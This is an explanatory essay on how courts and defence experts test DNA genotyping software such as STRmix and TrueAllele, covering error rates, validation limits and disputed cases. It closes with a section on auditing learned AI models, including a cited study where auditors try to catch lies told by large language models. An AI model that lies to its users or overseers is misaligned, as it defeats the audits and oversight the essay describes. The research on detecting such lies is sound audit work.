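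Prosecution experts in *Caneiro* offered this rule as the most concise statement of STRmix's error rate. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender objected that the rule assumes the program works properly, which is what the prosecution had to show. The objection is right. Testing the program against the rule reveals a fault if more strangers get high ratios than the rule allows, but a program that passes on one set of samples could still fail on another.

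The office also objected that the rule does not show how often non-contributors get any ratio above 1. When t is 1, the limit is 100%. The rule also assumes that the non-contributor is the kind of person assumed in the calculation, normally an unrelated stranger. A contributor's brother could get a high ratio much more often.

### How many clean trials an error rate needs

The other way to estimate an error rate is to count errors. Suppose a program makes a certain kind of error with probability p, and n independent trials produce none. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

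(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A program that passes 20,000 trials without an error could still have an error rate of 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

The trials also have to be independent. Comparing one mixture with 10,000 random profiles gives 10,000 comparisons but tests only once whether the program can handle a mixture of that kind. If the program misinterprets the mixture, that error affects all 10,000 comparisons. The Virginia study's three million comparisons involved only 101 profiles from the evidence.

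### Where "1 in 146 trillion" comes from

In *Anderson*, Perlin also estimated an error rate of 1 in 146 trillion for the result itself. He explains in his Forensic Magazine column that, at a ratio of 11.5 trillion, "only 1 in 146 trillion people would match as strongly".

Nobody could have counted errors as rare as 1 in 146 trillion, a number about 18,000 times the world's population. Supporting that rate would take about 440 trillion independent trials without an error. Buckleton testified that the makers of STRmix had run 9 billion comparisons with non-contributors. Even if all of those comparisons had been independent and free of errors, they would have supported a rate of only 1 in 3 billion.

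The figure is therefore a prediction from TrueAllele's own model. It shows how rarely a random person would match so strongly, assuming the program weighted the genotypes correctly and the population data were right. If a coding fault or a wrong number of contributors distorted the weights, both the ratio and its error rate would be wrong. The figure also does not account for a mislabelled tube or contamination in the laboratory.

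Bove called the rate "infinitesimally small" and treated it as evidence of reliability. He didn't need that figure, because the counted rate from Virginia was low enough to support his conclusion. But a jury could easily misunderstand the figure and think there was only a 1 in 146 trillion chance that the DNA evidence was mistaken.

When defence counsel suggested that a coding error might affect a ratio, Perlin answered that this was "hypothetically possible" but that extensive testing had found no such error. This was a better answer than the 1 in 146 trillion figure because it relied on tests that people had run.

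The court also relied on Cybergenetics' comparison with five other programs, whose ratios it called similar. Perlin's column shows that they varied widely:

| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |

All six programs linked Anderson to the gun, but the highest ratio was about 10 billion times the lowest. Some of the difference is expected because LRmix, for example, does not use peak heights. A juror who heard only that the programs agreed would not know that two of them gave ratios in the low thousands.

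### The science advisers and the 31 laboratories

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported on how well research supported several forensic methods. The *Caneiro* prosecutors quote its finding on DNA software in their closing brief to Lemieux. The advisers found probabilistic genotyping promising, but thought published evidence supported it only for mixtures of up to three people who each contributed at least 20% of the DNA. They expected this range to grow as researchers published more studies, and wanted people with no stake in the outcome to take part in those studies.

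STRmix's developers replied with a study that pooled the validation work of 31 laboratories. It covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people and more than 28 million comparisons with non-contributors. In 2,293 of the mixtures, at least one person had supplied less than 20% of the DNA. The developers concluded that STRmix was valid well beyond the advisers' limits. Buckleton wrote to ask the advisers whether they agreed, but they did not respond.

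The study greatly extended the range of samples that researchers had tested. But the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender complains that the study gives no error rates for different kinds of sample and does not publish the underlying data. Readers cannot tell how many of the mixtures resembled a given case. Only one of the 31 laboratories tested related contributors, in a single mixture.

Unlike the advisers, Butler and colleagues' review for NIST, published in final form in December 2024, drew no general line between reliable and unreliable samples. It warned against using a program's overall record to judge its reliability in a particular case, because so many features of a sample affect the result. The defence in *Caneiro* quoted this warning. Lemieux quoted a more encouraging passage, which recommends testing a method on samples more complex than the one in the case. The two passages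 are consistent because a good result on harder samples, unlike a good average, is a reason to trust the program on an easier one.

The wording of the review had already affected one case, *United States v. Russell* (2024), in which a trial judge had admitted STRmix evidence without holding a hearing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this error was not harmless, relying largely on NIST's 2021 draft. Bove explains that the draft had criticised the lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA, and that the final version dropped this criticism. The final version still said that too little data was public for outsiders to assess these programs.

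Bove declined to follow *Russell* because the trial judge in *Anderson* had held a hearing and because outside review had never been decisive under *Daubert*. *Russell* is not binding precedent, and it did not find STRmix unreliable. It supports holding a hearing more than it supports excluding the evidence.

### Who does the testing

Buckleton gave the court in *Caneiro* a list of 101 articles supporting STRmix. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender counted 85 that people involved in developing the program had helped write. Most of the other 16 did not test the program's reliability. The office found only one peer-reviewed test by independent researchers, and that study, by Riman and colleagues, used a version of STRmix that neither laboratory in the case had used.

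Lemieux pointed to another independent study, in which a university student named Boodoosingh and her colleagues interpreted one laboratory's data with another laboratory's settings. Fewer than 0.05% of the ratios above 50 would have led to a different or misleading conclusion. Lemieux also regarded the laboratories' own studies as independent, because analysts are salaried scientists who gain nothing if their employer's software succeeds. That may be true of the analysts, but Bode Technology, the private laboratory in *Caneiro*, receives a fee for each sample it analyses with STRmix.

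In their brief to Lemieux, the prosecutors asked who would do all this work "if not them". The New Jersey State Police had spent thousands of hours on their own validation. Keith Inman, a defence expert, could not finish assessing the data from that validation, and estimated that Bode's data would take him another six to eight months.

The cost is a real obstacle, and a developer's study can be sound. The main risk is that people who want a program to succeed will choose samples on which it does well. If developers published their data, outsiders could check for this without making hundreds of mixtures themselves. Riman and colleagues used public data and published the ratios they obtained.

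### Why one error rate is not enough

The FBI study's false inclusion rate of 0.1% is an average over many kinds of sample. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, the rate for four-person mixtures was 4%. If the two figures count errors in the same way, four-person mixtures made up at most a few per cent of the comparisons. In the NIST researchers' study, 14 of STRmix's 17 false inclusions came from four-person mixtures.

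Buckleton has argued against quoting any single rate for STRmix, because the rate would depend mostly on which samples the researchers happened to choose. He is right, but this is a reason to publish separate rates for different kinds of sample, as the defence wanted. He also testified that the false inclusion rate could be measured for an individual sample in the case, but that nobody was doing so.

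The two sides disagreed about whether these results were errors. Michael Coble, a prosecution expert, called them fortuitous matches, since even a program that works correctly will give some strangers a ratio above 1. Lemieux agreed. The distinction matters when judging the software, but the ratio still counts against a defendant who is one of those strangers. Laboratories can reduce this danger by not reporting low ratios. The New Jersey State Police do not report ratios below 1,000, but Bode does.

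### Bode's 55 mixtures

The dispute over Bode's validation study in *Caneiro* shows how hard it is to decide whether a sample falls within the tested range. Bode made 55 different mixtures of DNA from two, three or four people. The smallest amount from any one person was 25 picograms, about as much as four human cells contain, and the smallest share of a mixture from any one person was about 5%.

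Some of the samples in the case were more difficult. STRmix estimated that the smaller contributor left 17.5 picograms of DNA in one sample and 19.8 in another. In a third, the smaller contributor supplied only 3% of the DNA. The defence argued that Bode should not have reported results for these samples or for others close to the limits.

Even within the limits, Bode had few samples at the difficult end. The formula for clean trials shows how little they could establish alone, assuming that STRmix handled every one correctly:

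| Bode's test mixtures | Number | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 5% |
| One person left only 25 picograms | 11 | 24% |
| One person left only 25 picograms, and that was about 5% of the DNA | 2 | 78% |

This calculation is too harsh on Bode because it ignores tests of similar samples. Buckleton testified that STRmix's ratios shrink steadily towards 1 as the amount of DNA falls, and that he had found no amount below which they began to behave differently. If so, good results at 50 and 25 picograms are some reason to trust the program at 20. Lemieux accepted this argument, reasoning that the program does the same mathematics however little DNA there is, so with less DNA the result becomes less informative but not less reliable.

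That is true if the program's assumptions about missing alleles and uneven peaks still hold for a few cells' worth of DNA. Testing such samples is meant to check whether those assumptions hold.

Lemieux also noted that no sample in the case was below both of Bode's limits. This is a weak answer, because a sample below one limit is still outside the range Bode tested. His point that the limits were uncertain was better. Copying small amounts of DNA is so uneven that a person's apparent share can differ widely from the share the laboratory put in. In one of Bode's test mixtures, STRmix put a person's share at 38% when the laboratory had aimed for 9%. The defence thought such gaps might show that STRmix estimated shares badly, while Lemieux attributed them to biology. On either view, a difference of a few picograms or percentage points may not separate a tested sample from an untested one.

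The number of contributors to a sample is a clearer limit. Bode refuses to run STRmix on samples with more than four, and none of the analysts who testified thought their own validation studies justified going higher. One of the peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies in *Anderson* covered mixtures of up to ten people. A limit on contributors works only if the analyst counts them correctly.

### Relatives

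Bode did not test any mixtures of relatives, although the only possible contributors it considered in *Caneiro* were five members of one family. For one sample, the likelihood ratio for Paul Caneiro was 446 million when the alternative was an unrelated stranger. When the alternative was his brother, it was 5.9, according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender.

Bode had not validated the sibling calculation and did not use it in casework. Lemieux agreed that it would have been wrong to report an unvalidated result. He also found that the reported ratios answered the question the laboratory had asked, and that lawyers could explain the family relationships to the jury. STRmix has most trouble with relatives who contributed roughly equal amounts of DNA, and he found no sample in the case with this problem. One family member had a rare mutation that made her DNA easy to distinguish.

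These are good reasons to think that STRmix separated the mixtures correctly, but they do not justify treating a stranger, rather than a sibling, as the alternative source of the DNA. The laboratory's failure to validate the sibling calculation is not a good reason to give the jury only the larger number from the calculation that assumes a stranger.

Better methods are available. Buckleton and his colleagues have suggested generating profiles for imaginary relatives and checking how often they match the sample. *Probabilistic Genotyping of Single Cell Replicates from Mixtures Involving First-Degree Relatives* describes analysing the cells individually, so that the relatives' DNA is never mixed on one chart.

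### Exclude the result or let the jury weigh it?

Most judges leave gaps in validation to cross-examination, but two federal trial judges have excluded STRmix results. In September 2015, Michigan police found a gun in a locked chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. The chest belonged to another man, who had the only key. STRmix indicated that Gissantaner had supplied 7% of the DNA on the gun and produced a likelihood ratio of at least 49 million. In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner*, Judge Neff (2019) wrote that the case rested "fundamentally, if not entirely" on this DNA. She appointed two experts, heard from both, and excluded the result.

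In 2021, the federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed her decision. According to Lemieux's summary, the test was whether anyone could assess the method's reliability, not whether the method was always right. The court noted that STRmix's overall accuracy was above 99% and that false inclusions usually had low likelihood ratios. The second point helped the prosecution more, because the ratio in this case was high, at 49 million. The overall accuracy is little evidence of how accurate STRmix is for people who supplied only 7% of the DNA, far below the 20% in the science advisers' report.

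The other exclusion came on 30 March 2025 in *United States v. Johnston*, less than four weeks after Lemieux admitted the evidence in *Caneiro*. A federal judge in New York excluded DNA from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a brief by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues for three organisations that support the defendant, she did so because the laboratory had not shown that it could handle such a complex sample and the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed.

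Relatives and the limits of a laboratory's testing were central to both cases, but the DNA could prove much less in *Johnston*. Nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter, so the jury would have learned little from even a perfectly accurate ratio. According to Hausman and colleagues, the judge also excluded the result as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. The government appealed, but to get the evidence before a jury, it would have to overturn those two findings as well as the one about reliability.

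## Tests the defence can run itself

Laboratories seldom test a program on samples just like the one in a particular case. A defence expert who can run the program can test it on similar samples with known contributors or compare its result with another program's.

An expert can see from the code which settings a program uses, but would struggle to tell how much each one matters without running it. Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020), in *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, ran the open-source program LRmix on the mixtures that New York's medical examiner had made to test FST. Raising the assumed rate of drop-out increased the likelihood ratios, and raising the correction for shared ancestry reduced them. At some values of each setting, the average result for people who had contributed to the mixture wrongly pointed towards exclusion.

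Reading works better for rarely triggered faults, like STRmix's midnight fault, and for explaining a strange result that a test has turned up.

### Robust adversarial testing

Abebe and colleagues turn the idea of testing on similar samples into a formal procedure, which they call robust adversarial testing. It has three parts:

- A is the tool. It takes an input, such as the DNA data and a suspect's profile, and returns an output, such as a likelihood ratio.
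- F is a family of test distributions. Each distribution, Q, describes one kind of input that resembles the case. In practice, it is a set of test samples of that kind.
- The check examines how well A performs on one distribution and returns either Pass or Fail.

The tool passes the whole test only if:

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

A tool therefore fails if it does badly on any one set of test samples, even if its average is good. Suppose the sample in the case has two contributors and 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, about three-quarters of it from one person. The defence might test the tool on three sets of two-person mixtures: those with that much DNA, those analysed with the same make of laboratory equipment, and those in which one person left two to four times as much DNA as the other.

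Ideally, the defence would begin with a database of every possible sample and the correct answer for each. Abebe and colleagues suggest instead using the combined data from existing validation studies, including PROVEDIt, the public collection from Rutgers University.

Next, the defence chooses the inputs by listing the features of its own sample that might affect the program and pulling out the test samples that share them. For a sample with 100 picograms of DNA, it might take test samples with 95 to 105. It repeats this for other features and combinations of features. The facts of a case can suggest features that a general study would omit. Matthews and colleagues mention a case of assault by eight Hasidic men, in which people questioned whether DNA software could distinguish between members of such a close-knit community.

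Finally, the defence chooses a measure of performance and a pass mark. The false inclusion rate is an obvious measure, but the cut-off should suit the case. If the program gave the defendant a ratio of 10 million, counting the non-contributors with ratios near that size is more useful than counting all those with ratios above 1.

### An invented example

Suppose a tool makes 10 errors on 1,000 test mixtures, and 4 of those errors are on the 40 mixtures that resemble the defendant's.

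| Test mixtures | Number | Errors | Error rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Similar to the defendant's | 40 | 4 | 10% | 3% to 24% |
| The rest | 960 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.4% |

If errors occurred at random, the chance of four or more falling in this group of 40 would be about 1 in 2,600. The tool is therefore almost certainly worse on samples like the defendant's, but 40 samples are too few to estimate precisely how much worse. The error rate on such samples could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

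If the tool makes no errors on the 40 similar mixtures, the formula for clean trials still gives a highest plausible error rate of about 7%, well above the tool's overall rate of 1%. The clean result is reassuring, but it does not show that the tool is as accurate on these samples as on the others. The defence would need about 300 similar mixtures without an error to bring the limit down to 1%.

### Choosing the samples and the pass mark

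A prosecutor could object that the defence searched for a group on which the tool happened to do badly. With 20 features, the defence could match samples on one feature in 20 ways and on two features in 190 ways. If it tried all 210 groups, with 40 samples in each, the chance of finding one as bad as the group in the example by luck alone could be as high as 8%, compared with 1 in 2,600 for a single group.

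Requiring the tool to pass on every distribution makes this problem worse. A program that errs on 1% of samples from every group has about a 6% chance of failing a check that allows at most one error in 40 samples. If the defence runs that check on 20 separate groups, the program has a 71% chance of failing at least once, even though it is equally accurate on all of them.

The best answer is for the defence to write down the groups it will test and its pass mark before running the program. It could file the list under seal, so that the prosecution would not learn its strategy unless the defence used the results. A judge could then see whether the defence had tested three groups or two hundred.

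Abebe and colleagues would fail a tool if the defence's group of test samples is too small to measure the tool's performance with confidence, because a lack of suitable data may show that nobody has tested the tool enough. This is fair when laboratories have neglected an important kind of sample, such as mixtures of relatives. But the defence could also describe the sample in its case so narrowly that hardly any test data match it. If the maximum error rate were 5%, a tool with no errors on 40 samples would still fail, because its true error rate could plausibly be 7%. It would need about 60 samples without an error to pass.

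Judges could limit this by starting from features that scientists already consider important. In a 2017 addendum to their report, the president's science advisers told judges to ask whether validation studies cover the amount and quality of DNA in the sample, the number of contributors and the suspect's share (quoted in William Thompson's 2023 *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*). If the defence wanted to add a feature, its expert could explain why it might matter.

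The weakest part of the proposal is that the defence, with guidance from researchers, sets the pass mark, and a defendant has an incentive to choose one that the tool cannot meet. Abebe and colleagues prefer a pass-or-fail result because judges and juries must eventually decide whether to trust the tool, but they mention the alternative of reporting its worst error rate in the family. That seems better for a trial, because jurors who hear that the tool was wrong on 4 of 40 similar samples can weigh that figure without accepting anybody's pass mark.

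### Two programs and one plastic bag

Comparing two programs is easier because it doesn't require samples with known contributors. Riman and colleagues recommend using a second program as an extra check, especially for samples with little DNA. In 2022, Wisconsin judge Carolina Stark refused to admit STRmix evidence in Troy Williams's case and criticised the lack of comparisons with other programs.

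The best-documented disagreement comes from a federal drug case in California. STRmix and TrueAllele both analysed DNA from a plastic bag of drugs, and both results supported the conclusion that none of it was the defendant's. STRmix favoured that conclusion by a factor of 24, and TrueAllele by a factor of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If the other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag, the STRmix result would have reduced them to about 4 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would have changed them to 12,000 to 1 against.

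The usual roles were reversed, with the defendant asking for the DNA tests and the prosecution trying to have the results excluded. The prosecution also asked ESR, the institute behind STRmix, to rerun the program with different settings, so it evidently saw value in testing the software when the result hurt its own case.

Thompson (2023), who had advised the prosecution, compared the two results locus by locus in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. He traced the gap to differences including how the programs modelled the peaks, how much DNA they estimated each person had left, and which peaks they counted. He also criticised TrueAllele for using an "ad hoc" method to assign ratios at some loci. Both developers replied that the difference in which peaks were counted explained most of the gap.

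The laboratory ignored peaks lower than 40 relative fluorescence units (rfu), which left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele used 210 peaks at 21 loci. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, report what happened when they ran STRmix at other thresholds:

| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Factor in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
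| STRmix, 40 rfu (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele | 210 | 1.2 million |

They conclude that more data gave more information. That is true down to 20 rfu, but the 16 peaks added below that level weakened the result. Some of those peaks may have been noise or matched the defendant by chance.

STRmix's side made the same comparison in a letter to the journal, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). With the threshold at 25 rfu, its version of the program calculated that the DNA results were about 125,000 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed than if he had. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 rfu added 11 alleles, seven of which did not match the defendant.

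The two replies therefore support part of Thompson's explanation but reject his suggestion that the gap casts doubt on the programs. In answer to other criticisms he made, Perlin and his co-authors say that the ad hoc rule came from a validation study of missing alleles, and that TrueAllele gave small weights of about 0.0002 to two pairs of alleles that Thompson thought it had ruled out.

Thompson recommended that laboratories rerun such samples with different thresholds, and with an extra contributor, and report any large change. The STRmix letter strongly objects that an analyst who did this would have at least four ratios, or 12 numbers with the upper and lower limits for each, and no way of knowing which was best. The analyst might also be tempted to pick the most convenient one. The letter reports that with a third contributor and a threshold of 10 rfu, the factor fell to 4, which would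 have almost neutralised the evidence.

This is a good argument against letting an analyst choose a setting after seeing the results, but a weaker one against telling the court that the ratio depends heavily on the setting. A juror who heard only the figure of 24 would not know that a different threshold could have put the ratio in the millions. The reruns show that nobody should treat 24 as a precise measurement, though they don't show which ratio is closest to the truth.

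The hearing ended without a ruling, and there was no trial. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charge and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted in March 2023.

*A tale of two PG systems*, a later study by Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins of Virginia's state laboratory, suggests how common such gaps are. They ran both programs on 48 mock casework samples and compared 152 pairs of ratios. The programs led to the same conclusion in about 91% of comparisons. They directly contradicted each other in two, and in another 12 only one program was inconclusive. The ratios differed most for people who had left little DNA. When the researchers reran seven of the disputed mixtures in STRmix at a threshold of 10 rfu, the ratios moved closer together.

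### The Hillary case

In *New York v. Hillary*, TrueAllele and STRmix gave conflicting results on whether DNA evidence linked the defendant to the crime. Prosecutors accused Oral Nicholas Hillary of murdering 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Cybergenetics examined more than a hundred items with TrueAllele and found no DNA evidence connecting Hillary to the crime. Prosecutors then hired John Buckleton, who ran STRmix on data from the victim's fingernails and got a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed DNA.

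The STRmix letter quotes an email from Perlin about TrueAllele's results for the fingernails. He said that at best the loci cancelled one another out, giving a ratio near 1, and that most runs pointed to exclusion. Hillary might still have contributed 1% to 5% of the DNA, he said, but the analysis did not support that.

The threshold was again in dispute. According to Cybergenetics' *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016), Buckleton ignored peaks below 50 rfu, although STRmix had been validated at 30. Perlin told the defence that the program would exclude Hillary at the lower threshold. Cybergenetics later wrote in *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) that a different threshold had changed STRmix's ratios a million-fold in both this case and the California one. These claims come from a competitor, but the STRmix letter also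 describes the threshold as a plausible explanation.

Judge Felix Catena excluded the STRmix result in August 2016 and refused to reconsider in September. Buckleton had told him that a laboratory should do its own validation of the program before using it, and the laboratory in this case had not. The missing validation was a simpler reason to exclude the result than the disagreement between the programs, which had given the defence a reason to question it.

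Hillary's case also shows a danger in comparing programs. If prosecutors try a second program because the first did not implicate the suspect, an innocent suspect runs the risk of a false inclusion twice. The defence can likewise try a second program because the first implicated its client. Each side should therefore have to disclose every program and setting it tried before presenting any results.

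### Comparing programs on known samples

Real cases can't show which program was right, because nobody knows whose DNA the sample contained. The STRmix letter borrows Charles Berger's analogy of two weather forecasters who disagree. Their disagreement shows only that forecasts can differ, and we need their past records to know which one to trust.

Matthews and colleagues compared FST, LRmix and EuroForMix on DNA mixtures with known contributors, using about 1,200 results for contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors. On average, the likelihood ratios from all three programs supported including the contributors and excluding the non-contributors. LRmix gave non-contributors lower ratios than FST did, while EuroForMix gave them higher ones. These differences shrank greatly when the researchers matched the programs' settings as closely as they could.

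Some differences remained, and Matthews and colleagues emphasise that they were statistically significant. But with so many results, even a small difference would be significant. The study is better evidence that default settings can matter as much as the choice of program.

STRmix and EuroForMix usually agree fairly well about true contributors. Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared them on 129 mixtures and found that, excluding people with rare alleles, the two programs' ratios for a known contributor were within a factor of 100 of each other 84% of the time. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes the programs as generally agreeing within a factor of 10, which suggests closer agreement than Cheng and colleagues' figures do.

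EuroForMix and STRmix differ more about people who did not contribute to the DNA sample. Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™*, trace this to a basic feature of EuroForMix's method, which searches for the best-fitting values twice, once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that a stranger did. The first search can adjust each person's estimated share of the DNA so that an innocent suspect fits better. STRmix instead averages over many possible values.

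In one test, researchers invented a false suspect by combining alleles from the true contributors to a four-person mixture that looked as if it came from three people. EuroForMix gave this suspect a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 million, while STRmix gave less than 1 in a billion. EuroForMix's calculation used three roughly equal shares of the DNA with the suspect included, but shares of about 68%, 32% and almost nothing without him. The sample was deliberately difficult, so the test is a poor guide to how often such errors happen.

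The researchers then checked the programs' calibration, meaning whether ratios of a given size are right as often as they should be. They used Cheng and colleagues' data, which had 338 comparisons for contributors and 31,912 for non-contributors. Given those numbers, between 51% and 91% of the people with ratios from 100 to 1,000 should have been true contributors. The actual figures were 4 of 6 for STRmix and only 5 of 32 for EuroForMix, so EuroForMix's ratios in this range overstated the evidence.

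Three of the authors developed STRmix, and their table contains a less favourable result that they do not discuss in detail. STRmix gave four non-contributors ratios between 100,000 and 1 million, and EuroForMix gave three. For this many comparisons, the rule that limits how often non-contributors get high ratios allows an average of about 0.3 such results. The authors warn that there are too few results at this level to judge accuracy, and one unusual mixture could account for several of them. A defence expert should still want to know what those four comparisons had in common.

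### When a disagreement shows an error

Even users of the same program can disagree. In the *STRmix (TM) collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (2019), 174 participants analysed two mixtures. For the one with less DNA, five participants excluded the person or called the comparison inconclusive, while the others reported ratios from 20,000 to 8 million. According to the accepted manuscript, the largest cause of the differences was the number of contributors participants assumed, and the random steps in the program's search mattered much less.

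An expert comparing two programs should therefore first run both with the same peaks, number of contributors and population data. If the gap between their results mostly closes, as it did in California, the inputs caused most of it. One result may still be unacceptable, because one laboratory may have thrown away useful peaks or the other may have counted noise. Tests on known samples can show which choice of peaks works better.

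If a large gap remains, the expert should compare the programs' ratios at each locus. Sometimes one ratio is plainly wrong, and such a comparison has exposed a fault in EuroForMix. In other cases, each ratio follows correctly from its program's model, and only a record of results on similar samples can show which model to trust.

Laboratories can also avoid relying on ratios that other programs might not reproduce. Two German expert groups recommend calling any ratio below 1 million inconclusive, partly because four programs had given ratios that differed by a factor of up to 10,000 for the same samples. A laboratory that follows this advice should still report results that point to exclusion.

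### What defence teams have done with the software

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often defence teams run tests like these. The rerun that exposed FST's dropped loci was a single comparison, not a test on a set of similar samples. In *Anderson*, the defence had the chance to run such a test but challenged TrueAllele mainly by asking for its code.

Large tests are difficult because, as Matthews and colleagues explain, many of the programs can analyse only one piece of evidence at a time. The researchers had to write extra software to run hundreds of mixtures automatically. A defence team also had to scan and partly transcribe FST's printed validation data. Matthews and colleagues recommend that public laboratories buy only programs that can process samples in batches, or at least favour them. STRmix's trial licence would also need to change, because it limits an expert to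 the data from one case.

Defence lawyers have had more success using the software to produce their own evidence. Cybergenetics' *Wright exoneration* (2025) describes the case of Edward Wright, who spent 41 years in prison for the murder of Penny Anderson in Massachusetts. The company worked with the New England Innocence Project to reanalyse DNA from a washcloth. TrueAllele calculated that the DNA evidence was 475 million times more probable if Wright had not contributed to it than if he had. STRmix, which used 12 peaks to TrueAllele's 230, put the figure at only 6.5, which counted as inconclusive. Prosecutors dropped the case in August 2025.

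This is the vendor's account, and the DNA may not have been the only reason for the decision. TrueAllele found that the victim had not contributed to the sample either, so the result helps Wright only if other evidence shows that the killer used the washcloth.

A similar gap appeared in *People v. Robinson*, a New York case unrelated to the Pennsylvania one of the same name. After Robinson's conviction, both programs analysed a fingernail sample that contained the victim's DNA. TrueAllele favoured exclusion by a factor in the trillions. STRmix favoured it by a factor of 666, which the laboratory's rules treated as uninformative. A more complete profile of the victim later raised STRmix's figure to 1,980. A defendant who sees only the word "uninformative" may never learn that the evidence favoured them. Laboratories should therefore give the defence the ratio as well as the label.

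## What changes when the system is a learned model

Source code reveals much less about a learned model than about a DNA program, because it describes only a general calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training, and a large model has billions of them. Two companies could run identical code with different weights and refuse different people.

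The code is still worth reading for the steps around the model, such as cropping a photograph or turning a score into a refusal, but a challenger needs other things to test the model itself.

| Material | What a challenger can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version that made the decision | Test the system that produced the result, not its successor |
| Repeated queries | Measure error rates, and see whether the same input always gets the same answer |
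| Scores as well as verdicts | See how close the decision was, and detect differences too small to change it |
| Weights | Search for inputs that make the model fail, and examine its internal calculations |
| Training data | Check whether it included enough people like the challenger, and look for wrong labels |
| Records of the settings, such as the cut-off score | Repeat the decision as the company made it |

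Different companies may hold these materials. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a business that builds a service on another company's model. The business has the logs, the standing instructions it gave the model and the documents the model looked up, but not the weights or the training data. A challenger may therefore have to make demands of two companies, one of which may be beyond the court's reach, as Cybergenetics was in *Deeds*.

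### How many queries a test needs

Suppose a model refuses 10% of applications from one group and 5% from another, although the applications are otherwise identical. A tester who sees only the verdicts needs this many applications from each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are treated alike. The 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The whole test takes about 860 queries.

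If the company allows only 50 queries, the tester can submit 25 applications from each group and should expect two or three refusals in one group and about one in the other. Even if one group had no refusals, the other would need at least six for the difference to be significant under a standard exact test. The chance of a significant result is about 1%, so the company could almost always say truthfully that the tester had found no significant difference.

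Better test designs need fewer queries. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the tester can submit each application twice, changing only the applicant's group. In the best case, where that change turns some approvals into refusals but never the reverse, about 160 pairs are enough.

Scores can help even more. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, refusal rates of 5% and 10% mean the averages are about 0.36 standard deviations apart. Detecting that takes about 120 applications per group. If changing the group on an application moves every score by a similar amount, 25 pairs might be enough to reveal the difference, which fits within the 50-query cap. A company that wants to limit queries should therefore at least supply the scores.

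### Whether queries are enough

Some faults could go undetected however many queries an auditor can realistically run. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each answer. White-box access covers the weights and every internal calculation, and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

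They mainly argue that nobody can try every input, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess where the failures are. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a mistake. Further training can show whether the model still has a harmful ability that the developer suppressed. Training data can help an auditor trace a problem to its source.

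Dijkstra's point about the limits of testing applies to queries too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could hold thousands of conversations without finding this. If nobody could tell from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers this way. They accept that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

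*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Queries work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. Some tasks may still need more access, so it is useful to ask which ones.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the number of queries and the amount of internal access. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing scores and internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The benefit of scores in the bell-curve example may therefore not carry over to every model.

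Internal access mattered more when the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. The auditor's score was how often it ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's inner layers, and 92% with only 100 transcripts and a view of one inner layer. Auditors with the most data and full access averaged 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 67% on new kinds.

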